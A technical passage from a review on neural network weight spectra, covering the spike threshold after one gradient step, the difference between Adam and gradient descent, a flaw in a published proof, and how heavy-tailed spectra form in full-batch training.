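In the simpler case where r equals y, the vector Xᵀy/n is an average of the inputs, weighted by their labels. Inputs that point along the teacher's direction β tend to have larger labels, which shifts the average towards β. For the teacher in these experiments, y = log(1 + exp(β·x)) plus noise, the expected value of this average is exactly β/2.

A finite dataset adds a random error to each of the d coordinates. These errors have a total squared length of about d/n times the mean squared label, which for d = 1000 and n = 2000 is 0.51. The useful part has a squared length of only 0.25. Moniri, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step*, give the resulting cosine between this vector and the teacher's direction:

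cosine = c₁ / √(c₁² + (d/n)·E[y²]),

where c₁ is the strength of the linear part of the teacher, here 0.5. The cosine is about 0.58 with 2,000 examples and 0.81 with 8,000. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.03, so even the smaller dataset gives a good first guess at β.

The vector captures only the linear part of the teacher. If the labels were (β·x)² − 1, for example, they would be uncorrelated with every input coordinate, and the vector would be pure noise however many examples it averaged. The log(1 + exp) teacher avoids this problem because it has a strong linear part.

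### When the spike appears

The spike threshold is a norm of (hd)^(1/4), or about 35 for a 1500 × 1000 matrix. Ba and colleagues proved that it also applies to the first gradient step, although the added matrix depends on the data. They also calculated where the spike goes. Let θ be the norm of the added matrix divided by √d. Above the threshold, the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW/d is

λ = (1 + θ²)(h/d + θ²) / θ².

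At a norm of 35 this gives 4.95, the upper edge of the bulk, so the spike grows out of the edge and doesn't jump. It reaches 7.7 at a norm of 70 and 125 at a norm of 350. Every other singular value moves by an amount that shrinks to zero as the matrix grows. (Liu uses the size of the first-step gap to predict how many further steps a heavy tail takes to appear.)

The spike's singular vector is a mixture of the gradient's direction and random directions from the initial matrix. Its squared overlap with the gradient's direction is

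1 − (h/d + θ²) / (θ²(1 + θ²)).

This is zero at the threshold, 0.78 at twice the threshold and close to 1 far above it. A spike that has only just left the bulk therefore contains almost no information about the teacher, even if the gradient does.

We estimate that plain gradient descent in the set-up of Kothapalli and colleagues needs a step size η of about 1,600 for its update to reach a norm of 35. The norm of the update's rank-one part is η·μ₁·‖Xᵀr/n‖/√d. With n = 2000, the squared length of Xᵀr/n is about 1.32, of which 0.25 comes from the teacher, 0.37 from the network's initial output and 0.70 from chance. This makes the norm of the update about 0.022η.

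That estimate is probably too low. The part that comes from the network's own output points against the initial weights, so at first it shrinks them instead of adding something new. Ignoring this output gives 2,100, and roughly correcting for its effect gives 2,500. A reasonable estimate is therefore about 2,000. The threshold also depends on how the loss is defined, since without the factor of one half every gradient would double and the threshold would halve.

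The experiments broadly agree with this estimate. Kothapalli and colleagues trained the network for one step at nine step sizes between 0.001 and 3000, with five runs at each. At a step size of 0.1, where the update was about 16,000 times too weak to produce a spike by the estimate above, the spectrum after plain gradient descent was almost identical to the initial one. At 2000 there was a clear spike, and this was also the step size at which the training and test errors began to fall and the top singular vector began to align with β.

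Ba and colleagues had found the same pattern in their simulations, where a step size of 2 produced a spike and left the Marchenko–Pastur bulk intact. They scale weights and outputs differently, so their step size of 2 corresponds to 2d, or 2000, here.

### Larger steps and harder teachers

Later theory is mostly about what the network can learn from this one step, but some of it also affects what we should expect of the spectrum. It distinguishes two kinds of large step. In one, the update matches the initial matrix in spectral norm, and in the other it matches in Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries or, equivalently, of all squared singular values. For a 1500 × 1000 Gaussian matrix, the spectral norm is about 70 and the Frobenius norm about 1,225. The two norms are equal for a rank-one matrix, so by the estimate above, plain gradient descent would need a step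 size of roughly 3,200 to match the initial spectral norm and 56,000 to match the initial Frobenius norm.

Ba and colleagues proved that steps of the first kind improve the network's predictions, but not beyond those of the best linear model, even after refitting the second layer. With steps of the second kind, the network can beat this limit for some teachers. A single learned direction is enough, because the hidden units can represent a nonlinear function along it.

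Moniri and colleagues studied the range in between, with step sizes proportional to n^α, and looked at the feature matrix, which contains the hidden units' outputs on a dataset. This matrix has one spike when α is below 1/4, two between 1/4 and 1/3, three between 1/3 and 3/8, and so on. The first spike corresponds to the learned direction, the second to its square and the third to its cube. The weight matrix has a single spike throughout, so a network's features can have several spikes when its weights have only one.

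*How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* (Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues, 2023) showed that when n is proportional to d, one step can learn only one direction, even if the teacher depends on several. The step therefore does not produce several spikes in the weights. Learning several directions in one step takes at least about d² examples, which is a million for d = 1000, and some directions need more.

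Two teacher functions illustrate the limits of learning a single direction. For y = x₁ + x₁x₂, the network learns only the direction x₁ in one step, but this is enough for it to fit x₁x₂ as well, because the product is linear in x₂ once x₁ is known. For y = x₁ + x₂x₃, the network again learns x₁, but this does not help it fit x₂x₃.

With steps large enough to match W₀ in Frobenius norm, the remainder also begins to matter. In *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step*, Cui, Pesce and colleagues (2024) treat the weights after such a step as a spike plus a wider random bulk. If the initial entries have variance 1, the bulk's variance becomes

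c = 1 + (‖remainder‖ / ‖W₀‖)²,

with both norms in the Frobenius sense. Their formula for the second term grows with the square of the step size, with the mean squared label and with the variance of the activation's slope. It falls as the number of examples per input dimension rises.

Cui and colleagues replace the remainder with independent random rows of the same size. They had a rigorous basis for treating the rows as nearly orthogonal, but they acknowledge ignoring any structure in the rows' covariance. The replacement worked well for predicting test error, which was their purpose, but it is a stronger assumption for the spectrum. The rows of the remainder are combinations of the same n inputs. With n = 2d, the largest eigenvalue of those inputs' sample covariance matrix is more than 30 times the smallest, even though the true covariance is the same in every direction. The new bulk therefore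 need not have exactly the Marchenko–Pastur shape.

In *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, Moniri and Hassani (2026) also describe the remainder at this step size as equivalent to independent noise that rescales the bulk, but they leave a full analysis to future work. Their theorems cover smaller steps, where the remainder is negligible. They show that a second step can add more spikes.

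In all of this theory, one step of plain gradient descent leaves the weight spectrum with a bulk, possibly wider than before, and at most one spike.

### Adam's first step

Adam's first step is equivalent to sign descent. In the version that Kothapalli and colleagues use, it moves every weight by 3.16η, so the Frobenius norm of the update is 3.16η√(hd).

The update's spectral norm is harder to find, because taking signs could in principle turn a rank-one matrix plus a little noise into something quite different. Kothapalli and colleagues state in Theorem 4.1 that for step size 1 the update's spectral and Frobenius norms both grow in proportion to √(hd), so a fixed share of the update stays in a single direction however large the matrix is.

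From this they derive two step-size scales for Adam. A step size of order 1/√h makes the update comparable to W₀ in spectral norm, and a step size of order 1, independent of the width, makes it comparable in Frobenius norm. They add that a step size of order 1 is enough to produce a spike. This is true, but it is larger than necessary for large matrices, because the spike threshold falls as the matrix grows.

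They also measured both norms for eight sizes of network, from 750 × 500 to 6000 × 4000, and found that both were proportional to √(hd), with the Frobenius norm at 3.16√(hd) and the spectral norm at 2.62√(hd). We can use the spectral norm to estimate Adam's threshold. For a 1500 × 1000 matrix, the spectral norm of the update is 2.62 × 1,225 × η ≈ 3,210η, which reaches 35 at a step size of about 0.011. The network's initial output has the same effect here as for gradient descent, and a rough correction for it raises the estimate to about 0.016.

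In the experiments, Adam produced no spike at a step size of 0.01 but produced one at 0.1, which fits either figure. At a step size of 1, the spike was very strong, and its singular vectors were almost the same as the top singular vectors of the update. At 10, the spectrum began to split into two humps, and at 2000 the split was complete.

Test error improved for step sizes between 0.01 and 1 and got worse above 1. Training error could still be low at these larger sizes, because the refitted second layer can compensate for a damaged first layer on the data used to fit it.

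Kothapalli and colleagues also found a spike after one step when they used small second-layer weights, as Ba and colleagues do. In that set-up, Adam produced a clear spike at a step size of 0.04, which corresponds to about 1.3 in the main experiments.

The two thresholds, about 2,000 and 0.011, differ by a factor of almost 200,000. Almost all of this gap comes from Adam's rescaling of the gradient, since the direction of the update is similar for both optimisers. The gap also widens as the network grows. If h, d and n increase together, the threshold for gradient descent rises in proportion to d, while Adam's falls as 1/√d.

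### A problem in the proof

The measured norms are consistent with Theorem 4.1, but they contradict a step in its proof. Kothapalli and colleagues approximate G₀ by a rank-one matrix proportional to a(yᵀX), and argue that for large n every entry of G₀ has the same sign as the corresponding entry of the approximation. The signs of a rank-one matrix also form a rank-one matrix, because each is the sign of a_i times the sign of an entry of yᵀX. If the argument held, the spectral and Frobenius norms would be equal and both lines would have a slope of 3.16, but the measured spectral slope is 2.62.

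The mistake is inferring the size of individual entries from a bound on the spectral norm. A matrix of independent random entries of typical size s has a spectral norm of about s(√h + √d), which is 70s here. A rank-one matrix with entries of the same size has a spectral norm of about s√(hd), or 1,225s. Each entry of the remainder can therefore be a substantial fraction of the corresponding gradient entry, even when the remainder's spectral norm is only a few per cent of the gradient's.

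The proof is meant to avoid this by taking n large enough that the remainder is smaller than the smallest entry of the rank-one matrix. But d grows with n, so the matrix gains entries and the smallest one approaches zero.

The proof also uses a rank-one approximation from Ba and colleagues, who assume a small second layer, while Kothapalli and colleagues use a large one. Replacing the labels y with the errors r easily fixes this second problem.

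We can check whether the remainder accounts for the measured gap. From the averages given earlier, the squared size of a typical remainder entry, relative to a typical entry of the rank-one part, is

(0.0975 × 1.40 / n) / (0.61² × 1.32 / d) ≈ 0.14,

where 0.0975 is the variance of the slope and 1.40 is the mean squared error at the start. The remainder's entries are therefore about 0.38 times as large as those of the rank-one part.

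If we divide each hidden unit's gradient by its a_i, then at a given input coordinate, two units' gradients share the rank-one part but have separate remainders, so their correlation is 1/1.14 ≈ 0.88. For two Gaussian numbers with correlation ρ, the average product of their signs is (2/π) arcsin ρ, which is 0.68 here. This is also the expected share of the sign matrix's squared Frobenius norm in its leading direction.

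The measured share is (2.62/3.16)² ≈ 0.69. Its agreement with the estimate suggests that the gap comes from the remainder, and that the theorem is right even though its proof is wrong. The estimated share depends on the ratio of n to d, not on their size, so the spectral norm should still grow as √(hd), but with a constant of about 2.6 instead of 3.16.

About 31% of the squared norm of Adam's update therefore lies outside the leading direction, compared with about 12% for plain gradient descent. Taking signs increases this share because it gives every entry the same size. Where the rank-one part is close to zero, the remainder determines the sign, and Adam scales that nearly random entry up to the size of the others.

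More data would reduce the share of Adam's update outside the leading direction, but slowly. With 8,000 examples instead of 2,000, the same calculation gives a share of about 21%. Kothapalli and colleagues kept n, h and d in the ratio 4:3:2 in all their norm measurements, so they did not test this.

### What the remainder does to the bulk

The next table compares the remainder with the initial matrix W₀. The Adam figures use the measured norms, and the gradient descent figures are estimates from the averages above. The last row shows the step size at which gradient descent's update would be as strong in the leading direction as Adam's is at a step size of 1.

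| Optimiser | Step size | Norm in the leading direction | Remainder relative to W₀ (Frobenius norm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0.011 | 35 | 2% |
| Adam | 0.1 | 320 | 18% |
| Adam | 1 | 3,210 | 177% |
| Adam | 10 | 32,100 | 1,770% |
| Gradient descent | 2,000 | 44 | 1.4% |
| Gradient descent | 146,000 | 3,210 | 99% |

The step size of 2000 that Kothapalli and colleagues used for gradient descent is close to its spike threshold, and its remainder is far too small to affect the bulk. Their step size of 1 for Adam is about 90 times its threshold, and its remainder is larger than the initial matrix.

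If that remainder behaved like independent noise, it would widen the bulk as isotropic gradient noise does. The variance of the entries would rise from 1 to about 4.1, and the upper edge of the bulk would rise from 4.95 to about 20. Hundreds of eigenvalues would then lie beyond the old edge after a single step, but they would not form a heavy tail.

At equal spike strength, most of this difference disappears, and Adam's remainder is only about 1.8 times as large as gradient descent's. The first step therefore gives little reason to think that Adam changes the bulk in a way that gradient descent with a large enough step cannot. Later steps could still make the two optimisers differ, for instance if only one optimiser's updates stay close to rank one.

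Adam's remainder is not quite independent noise, which may explain the two humps at a step size of 10. Each column of W corresponds to one input coordinate. In some columns, the rank-one part of the gradient is so strong that the rest of the gradient almost never changes an entry's sign. Adam's update to these columns is almost purely rank one, so apart from the spike they keep their initial randomness, with a variance of about 1. In columns where the rank-one part is weak, the signs are close to random, and the update adds entries about 30 times as large as the initial ones.

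By the estimate above, roughly a fifth of the columns are of the first kind at this step size. A matrix with two such unequal groups of columns should have two groups of eigenvalues, and a larger step should push the eigenvalue groups further apart, as it did in the experiment with step size 2000.

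## When does full-batch gradient descent leave the spectrum unchanged?

Gradient descent leaves the bulk of the spectrum unchanged if it changes the weights only slightly in total, or changes them a lot but only in a few directions. Both situations are common. With small enough steps, a network can fit its training data perfectly while the bulk stays as it was at initialisation. In very wide networks, the bulk can stay the same even when training changes the hidden features a lot.

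### How far a change can move the spectrum

Two standard bounds limit how far the eigenvalues can move. They apply to any change in a weight matrix, whichever optimiser made it.

The first bound depends on the rank r of W_t − W_0. Let F_t(λ) be the share of the eigenvalues of W_tᵀW_t that are at most λ. Then, for every λ,

|F_t(λ) − F_0(λ)| ≤ r/d.

The proof uses a subspace of d − r input dimensions on which W_t and W_0 act identically. If W_0 has k singular values above s, then there is a subspace of d − k dimensions in which it stretches no vector by more than a factor of s. The two subspaces share at least d − k − r dimensions, and W_t stretches no vector there by more than a factor of s either. W_t therefore has at most k + r singular values above s. Swapping the two matrices gives the bound in the other direction.

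In a matrix with 1,000 columns, a change of rank 10 can push at most 10 eigenvalues out of the bulk, however strong it is, so a tail of 100 eigenvalues requires a change of rank at least 100.

This bound is not enough by itself, because even the first gradient is only approximately low-rank. The second bound deals with the weak remainder. If we sort the singular values σ_i of each matrix by size,

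Σ (σ_i(W_t) − σ_i(W_0))² ≤ ‖W_t − W_0‖_F²,

where ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm. If the change has 1% of the Frobenius norm of W_0, for example, the root-mean-square movement of the singular values is at most 1% of their root-mean-square size.

A useful measure of the change in the weights is R = ‖W_t − W_0‖_F/√d. At most R²/ε² of the scaled singular values σ_i/√d can move by ε or more. For a 1500 × 1000 Gaussian matrix, these values initially lie between about 0.22 and 2.22. If R is 3, at most nine of them can move by 1 or more, and the limit is the same for a matrix with a million columns and the same R.

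Suppose we want 100 eigenvalues of WᵀW/d above 10, which is about twice the upper edge of the bulk. Each of the 100 scaled singular values has to rise from 2.22 or less to at least 3.16. The change in W therefore needs a rank of at least 100 and a Frobenius norm of at least 296, which is 24% of the norm of W_0. A change that adds only one large spike can reach this norm, but its rank is too low.

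We can also combine the bounds by splitting a change into a low-rank part and a remainder. For plain gradient descent's first step at a step size of 2000, the low-rank part can move one eigenvalue out of the bulk. The remainder has about 1.4% of the Frobenius norm of W_0, so it can barely move the others. A heavy tail requires a change that is still large after we remove its few strongest directions. For the tail to hold a fixed share of the eigenvalues as the matrix grows, the change must also spread over a number of directions proportional to d. Meeting both conditions doesn't guarantee a heavy tail, since independent noise can meet them and only widen the bulk.

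### Fitting the data without moving the bulk

Wang, Engel and colleagues (2022), in *Spectral evolution and invariance in linear-width neural networks*, proved that gradient descent can keep its changes this small. They studied the same kind of two-layer student as Kothapalli and colleagues, and let n, d and h grow in fixed proportion. Their theorems assume that

- the inputs are Gaussian, and the labels come from a smooth enough teacher plus noise
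- the activation function is nonlinear, has bounded first and second derivatives, and averages zero over Gaussian inputs (tanh qualifies)
- training changes only the first layer, and no second-layer weight exceeds 1 in absolute value.

The result for early training covers any fixed number of steps with a step size that does not grow with n. With high probability, the Frobenius norm of W_t − W_0 is at most a constant divided by √n. This bound follows from the size of the gradient, which has a prefactor of 1/(n√(hd)). The second-layer weights contribute at most about √h, the errors √n and the inputs √d, so the gradient is at most of order 1/√n. Since the norm of W_0 grows in proportion to n, every eigenvalue converges to its initial value, including the largest.

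But such steps barely train the network. Wang and colleagues note that the network's output on a new input also changes by at most order 1/√n. In the set-up of Kothapalli and colleagues, we estimated that one step of size η moves the weights by about 0.022η, which is almost exactly η/√n for n = 2000. A spike needs a step size that grows in proportion to n, which this result does not allow.

A second theorem covers the whole of training, with step sizes up to the order of n. It also assumes that the second-layer weights are independent with mean zero, and that h/d exceeds some constant. Under these conditions, the training loss falls to zero, and the total distance that the weights travel is at most

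4‖y − f₀(X)‖ / α,

where y − f₀(X) is the vector of the network's initial errors.

The constant α comes from the neural tangent kernel, an n × n matrix that compares the gradients of the network's output on each pair of training examples. The kernel's smallest eigenvalue at initialisation is at least 4α². Because α does not shrink as the network grows, a small movement of the weights can correct any pattern of errors on the training examples. Each initial error is of order 1, so the vector of n errors has length of order √n, and the weights travel a distance of the same order.

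R therefore stays below a constant throughout training. The second bound then limits how many singular values can move noticeably, however large the matrix is, so the bulk keeps its limiting shape. By the end of training, the network has fitted every training label, including the label noise.

The theorem does not rule out spikes. The spike threshold, (hd)^(1/4), also grows in proportion to √n, so the movement may be enough to push an eigenvalue out of the bulk if most of it is in one direction.

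The theorem's conditions are stricter than they may seem. The step size must be below

n / (4λ²(1 + √(n/d))²),

where λ is a bound on the first two derivatives of the activation function. For tanh, λ is 1, so with n = 2000 and d = 1000 the limit is at most 86, far below the 2,000 or so that a single step needs to produce a spike. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the large steps that make noise-free spectra interesting.

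The required width is also a problem. Wang and colleagues don't give a value for it, but putting rough numbers for tanh into their proof gives tens of millions of hidden units per training example, which no real network has.

Their simulations suggest the proof is far too pessimistic. They trained the first layer with full-batch gradient descent at a step size of 5 until the training loss was close to zero. R stayed roughly constant as n grew to 6,400, even though these networks had fewer hidden units than training examples. It also stayed constant with minibatches of 200 examples, for n up to 11,000. In a separate full-batch run with 3,000 hidden units, the spectrum still matched the initial one after the training loss had fallen below 0.00001. That network used a version of ReLU, an activation function with a kink, which the theorem doesn't cover.

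### Four ways to train the same network

Wang and colleagues also compared four ways of training a network with n = 2000, h = 1500 and d = 1000, all starting from the same initial weights. They trained both layers, so the theorems do not strictly apply. They used the activation, teacher and label noise of Kothapalli and colleagues, with some rescaling and a small extra term in the labels that depended on the length of the input.

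The last row of the table gives a kernel benchmark. It replaces the network with its linear approximation around the initial weights and takes the smallest weight change that fits the training data. The result is what the network would learn if training only reweighted its initial features.

| Training method | Step size | Epochs (approximate) | Weight spectrum | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
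| Full-batch gradient descent | 5 | 8,000 | Bulk unchanged | 0.364 |
| SGD, small steps | 0.1 | 4,000 | Bulk unchanged | 0.369 |
| SGD, large steps | 22 | 80 | Bulk and one spike | 0.238 |
| Adam | 0.092 | 20 | Heavy-tailed | 0.211 |
| Kernel benchmark | – | – | – | 0.319 |

In the full-batch run, each epoch is one step, and the step sizes add up to about 40,000. That total is about 20 times the size of the single step that would produce a spike in the set-up of Kothapalli and colleagues, but no spike appeared. With small steps, the errors shrink as the weights move, and so does the gradient, whereas a single large step moves the weights the full distance using the initial gradient. Dividing the same total step size into many small steps can therefore have a very different effect on the spectrum.

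Gradient noise was not sufficient for a heavy tail in these experiments. Neither SGD run produced one, although one step size was 220 times the other. If the two runs used the same batch size, the usual measure of noise strength also differed by a factor of 220. The larger step size was already close to the limit for smooth training, since Wang and colleagues report that the loss stops falling steadily when the step size is increased further.

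The same pattern appeared in an experiment with 5,000 examples, 2,500 hidden units and a teacher that depends on five directions. Full-batch gradient descent at a step size of 15 left the spectrum unchanged. SGD with batches of 8 examples produced one spike, while Adam with batches of 16 produced a heavy tail. This suggests that small batches alone are not enough to create a heavy tail, since SGD used the smaller batches and did not produce one.

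One of their SGD runs did end with a heavy-tailed spectrum, and it had a very poor test error of 1.475. They don't give its settings, so it is hard to tell whether noise was responsible. We can conclude only that SGD noise doesn't always produce a heavy tail.

A spike can also form without minibatch noise. Wang and colleagues repeated the full-batch experiment over a range of step sizes. The smallest left the spectrum unchanged, and the largest that still converged produced a spike aligned with the teacher's direction β. None of the step sizes produced a heavy tail. This is direct evidence about noise-free training, but only for step sizes at which gradient descent converges. Kothapalli and colleagues used far larger step sizes, in the thousands, though they trained only the first layer and for only a few steps.

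The Adam run is less informative about noise because it probably used minibatches too. Wang and colleagues don't state its batch size, but the most similar runs they describe used batches of 32 and 64. If it did use minibatches, the run shows that changing the optimiser and step size can produce a tail when gradient noise is present, but not whether Adam would produce the same tail without noise.

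Adam doesn't always produce a tail. These are the other runs with Adam on a teacher with one direction:

| Training method | Batch size | Layers trained | Weight spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, step size 0.001 | 100 | First only | Bulk unchanged |
| Adam, step size 0.002, for 700 epochs | 64 | Both | Bulk and one spike |
| Adam, step size 0.09, for 4 epochs, then SGD with very small steps | 32 | Both | Heavy-tailed |

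The spectrum did not visibly change with the smallest steps and developed a heavy tail with the largest, but the heavy-tailed run also used the smallest batches and so had minibatch noise. These runs differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of step size. Still, they suggest that using Adam is not enough by itself to produce a heavy tail. The last run used Adam for only about 250 steps before switching to SGD, so the tail probably formed early.

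The two bounds help explain why the theorem of Wang and colleagues may not apply to Adam with large steps. At a step size of 0.092, standard Adam moves every weight by 0.092 in its first step. The Frobenius norm of this change is 9% of that of W_0, and R is about 3.6. Twenty epochs with batches of 32 would be about 1,250 steps. Their combined effect could easily be as large as W_0, because Adam's rescaling keeps the updates from shrinking in proportion to the gradient. However, most of the first step is in one direction, so size alone does not explain the tail.

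### Very wide networks that learn features

The networks in Wang and colleagues' theorem can fit their data with very small changes to the weights, so they may behave much like the kernel benchmark. But an unchanged bulk does not imply that the hidden features have barely changed, as Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026) show for very wide networks in *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*.

They use the maximal update parameterisation, or μP, which scales the network's output and step size with the width N so that training changes the hidden features by a similar amount at every width. The network therefore keeps learning features even as N goes to infinity. In their main result for nonlinear networks, the batch size B, the number of steps T and the input dimension stay fixed while N grows. The spectrum of each hidden layer then consists of the original Marchenko–Pastur bulk and a finite number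 of outliers.

The bulk stays the same because the change in the weights has bounded rank. For one training example, the gradient of a hidden layer is a column vector, which describes how the units after the layer affect the output, times a row vector of the activations that enter the layer. Each example therefore adds a rank-one matrix, and T steps with B examples each produce a change of rank at most BT. Since BT is fixed, BT/N goes to zero as N grows. The argument holds whether the B examples are a new random batch at every step or the entire training set, so it doesn't depend on gradient noise.

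These rank-one matrices can still change the features a lot. Each has a spectral norm of order √N, as W_0 does, and acts in exactly the directions that the training examples use. But its Frobenius norm is also of order √N, while W_0's is of order N. The change is therefore strong along a few directions but negligible when averaged over all directions.

The positions of the outliers are harder to calculate. The usual formula for a spike assumes that the added matrix is independent of the random one, but in a trained network the added matrix depends on W_0 through the activations and gradients at every step. Lauditi and colleagues track this dependence with dynamical mean-field theory, a method from physics that replaces a very large system with equations for its average correlations and responses. If training has added S rank-one matrices, the outliers are the values of z at which a certain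 4S × 4S matrix has determinant zero. No such values exist at initialisation, but they appear as the updates accumulate. In a tanh network with three hidden layers and ten-dimensional inputs, the theory accurately predicted how the largest eigenvalues grew.

They also treat deep linear networks, which have several layers but no activation function. The width, the input dimension and the number of examples grow together, as in the theorems of Wang and colleagues. Without an activation function, the column vectors for different examples are linear combinations of the same C vectors, one per output, so the full-batch gradient has rank at most C, even with millions of examples. After T steps, the total change in a weight matrix has rank at most CT.

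The rank bound implies that no step size can give such a network a heavy tail within a fixed number of steps, as long as the number of outputs is also fixed. Full-batch gradient descent can therefore produce a tail in a few steps on a task with few outputs only if the activation is nonlinear, so that its slope varies.

For real networks, the rank bound often guarantees nothing. With batches of 100 examples, 1,000 steps add 100,000 rank-one matrices, but a layer of width 2,048 has rank at most 2,048. Lauditi and colleagues therefore checked their prediction on ResNets, image-recognition networks with shortcut connections between layers. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10 with μP, at widths from 256 to 2,048, and examined one convolutional layer near the start. After thousands of steps, a few outliers had left the bulk, but the bulk had not shifted. The outliers behaved similarly at every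 width.

The likely reason is that the updates overlap. Lauditi and colleagues note that training usually keeps the spikes in a low-dimensional subspace, so 100,000 rank-one matrices may add up to a strong change in only a few directions. But the theorem does not guarantee this tendency at realistic widths. Training on CIFAR-10 does not guarantee it either, since Martin and Mahoney obtained a heavy tail on the same images with a different network and a batch size of 2. Lauditi and colleagues also found that the bulk changes on tasks with many outputs, such as language modelling.

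## What happens over the next noise-free steps when the steps are large?

If full-batch training continues with large steps after the first spike, the bulk breaks up and the spectrum can become heavy-tailed, in some cases within ten steps. Kothapalli, Pang and colleagues first reported this in June 2024 in *Crafting Heavy-Tails in Weight Matrix Spectrum without Gradient Noise*, and published an expanded version in August 2025. Their experiments are the most direct evidence that heavy tails do not require gradient noise, but it is much less clear why the bulk breaks up.

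### From a spike to a heavy tail

The basic experiment continues the one-step runs with the same network, the same 2,000 examples and a constant step size.

In one run of full-batch Adam with a step size of 0.2, the spectrum had a single spike outside an intact bulk after the first step. The bulk had begun to decay by step 5 and had decayed further by step 10. At step 50, a heavy tail was starting to form. These stages match Martin and Mahoney's phases, except that there was no bleeding-out phase and only one spike. Kothapalli and colleagues expect the progression to be less orderly in real networks, with several spikes appearing before the bulk decays.

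The result does not depend on the large second-layer weights in this set-up. With small second-layer weights, Adam at a step size of 0.04 also produced a heavy tail after ten steps.

Ten steps can move the weights far because Adam's steps are large here. Without the usual correction for starting its averages at zero, Adam's step length grows at first. If a weight's gradient stays constant, the weight moves by 3.16η in the first step and by about 6.5η in the tenth, where η is the step size. At η = 1, ten steps can therefore move a weight by up to 55, compared with a typical starting size of 1.

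### How the step size changes the timing

The smaller the step size, the longer Adam takes to produce a tail:

| Adam step size | Steps after which there was a heavy tail | Step size × steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 1,000,000 (none at 10,000) | 10,000 |

Small steps are less effective at producing a tail, even when they add up to the same total distance. If only the total mattered, the last column would be constant. The main comparison shows spectra only at steps 1, 100 and 10,000, so the tail at 0.1 may have formed well before step 10,000. But the run at 0.01 had no tail after 10,000 steps, when its product was already 100.

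Liu, who was also an author of both versions, fitted a formula to the onset times of later full-batch Adam runs:

τ ≈ C · Δ₁^(−0.626) · d^(0.772)

Here τ is the step at which the spectrum first passes Liu's four-part test for a heavy tail, and Δ₁ is the distance between the spike and the edge of the bulk after the first step. The formula accounts for about 68% of the variation among runs that developed a heavy tail. Leaving out the other runs would bias the fit towards fast cases, so Liu also fitted a model that treats their onset as later than the end of the run. Including the dimension d also improved that model.

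In the formula, the delay before the tail appears depends mostly on step size. Halving the step size multiplies the delay by about 2.4, while doubling the network at a fixed step size lengthens it by only about 11%. Network size has little effect because, for a strong spike, the gap Δ₁ grows in proportion to η²h, which almost cancels the effect of the higher dimension.

If we start from 10 steps at a step size of 1, the formula predicts about 75 steps at 0.2 and 180 at 0.1. The first is reasonably close to the 50 steps Kothapalli and colleagues observed. The second is far below the 10,000-step checkpoint, so either the tail formed long before then or the formula fails for smaller step sizes. The two sets of runs also used different amounts of data and different tests for a tail.

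### Plain gradient descent

In the same set-up, plain gradient descent with a step size of 2000 also produced a heavy-tailed spectrum after ten steps, although the tail was lighter than Adam's with a step size of 1. In later runs by Liu, gradient descent did not produce a heavy tail.

Ten steps like the first could not have produced a tail with 100 eigenvalues beyond about twice the edge of the bulk. Moving that many eigenvalues so far requires a change of 24% of the Frobenius norm of W₀. The remainder of the first update has only about 1.4% of that norm, so ten such steps would add at most 14%. If the tail is that long, the later updates must have been much stronger than the first.

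They probably were, because a step size of 2000 is slightly too large for gradient descent to converge. Near the starting weights, the loss is roughly quadratic, and gradient descent overshoots by more at each step in any direction where the step size times the curvature exceeds 2. The largest curvature is approximately

μ₁² · s / d ≈ 0.37 × 2.91 / 1000 ≈ 0.0011,

where μ₁ is the average slope of tanh and s is the largest eigenvalue of the inputs' sample covariance matrix. This puts the limit at a step size of about 1,800. Above it, the errors grow from step to step, and so do the gradients, until the hidden units saturate or move into a region with lower curvature.

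This may reconcile the result with that of Wang and colleagues, who found a spike but no heavy tail at the largest step size for which full-batch gradient descent converged. The estimate describes only the start of training, so it cannot show that instability causes the tail.

### The heaviest tails

Kothapalli and colleagues obtained much heavier tails by rescaling W after each step to return its Frobenius norm to √(hd), approximately its starting value. These runs used 4,000 examples, 500 input dimensions and 3,000 hidden units. After ten steps, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov fit gave α = 1.58 for gradient descent at a step size of 5000 and α = 1.59 for Adam at a step size of 3.

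Under a power law with α = 1.58, about 26% of the tail eigenvalues are more than ten times the cut-off. In the untrained matrix, the largest eigenvalue is only about 5.7 times the smallest. If the fit covers a large share of the eigenvalues, a wider Marchenko–Pastur bulk cannot explain this result.

Rescaling W multiplies all its eigenvalues by the same number, so it cannot create a heavy tail directly. But it shrinks the contribution of earlier steps, so each new update has a larger relative effect. The step size for gradient descent was also more than three times the limit for convergence, by the estimate above.

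In a separate series of ten-step runs with 8,000 examples, Kothapalli and colleagues report Hill exponents between 2 and 2.5 for Adam at step sizes from 0.01 to 1. With the median as the cut-off, an untrained matrix of this shape already has a Hill exponent of about 2.45, so a value near the top of this range is not evidence of a heavy tail.

Lower exponents are better evidence that the bulk has changed shape. At a step size of 1, the 2024 version gives about 1.9 with 8,000 examples and 1.8 with 2,000. Widening the bulk without changing its shape would leave the exponent at 2.45. Even a single spike 100 times as large as the bulk edge would lower it only to about 2.43, because the formula averages over 500 eigenvalues. (Kothapalli and colleagues suspected that spikes had a large influence on their Hill exponents, which seems inconsistent with this calculation.) An exponent of 1.8 therefore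 means that the bulk has changed shape.

However, the new shape may not be a power law. If the bulk split into two well-separated humps of equal size, the Hill exponent could be 1.7 or lower without a heavy tail. Adam's spectrum began to split after one step at a step size of 10, so for very large steps we need to check the histogram as well as the exponent.

### Does the spike spread into the bulk?

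Kothapalli and colleagues think the tail develops from the spike. In their account, the first large step puts a strong signal into one direction, and later steps mix that signal with the bulk until many singular vectors share it. In the 2024 version, they state that the tail originates from the spike, but in the 2025 version they more cautiously attribute it to interactions between the spike and the bulk.

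Their main evidence comes from overlaps between singular vectors. If v̂_j is a singular vector of the weights after a step and v_k is a singular vector of the update that the step added, their overlap is

O_jk = (v̂_j · v_k)².

The overlap is 1 if the two vectors point along the same line, and about 0.001 on average for random directions in 1,000 dimensions. For each right singular vector of the weights, the overlaps with all 1,000 right singular vectors of the update add up to 1, so they show how that vector is divided among the update's directions.

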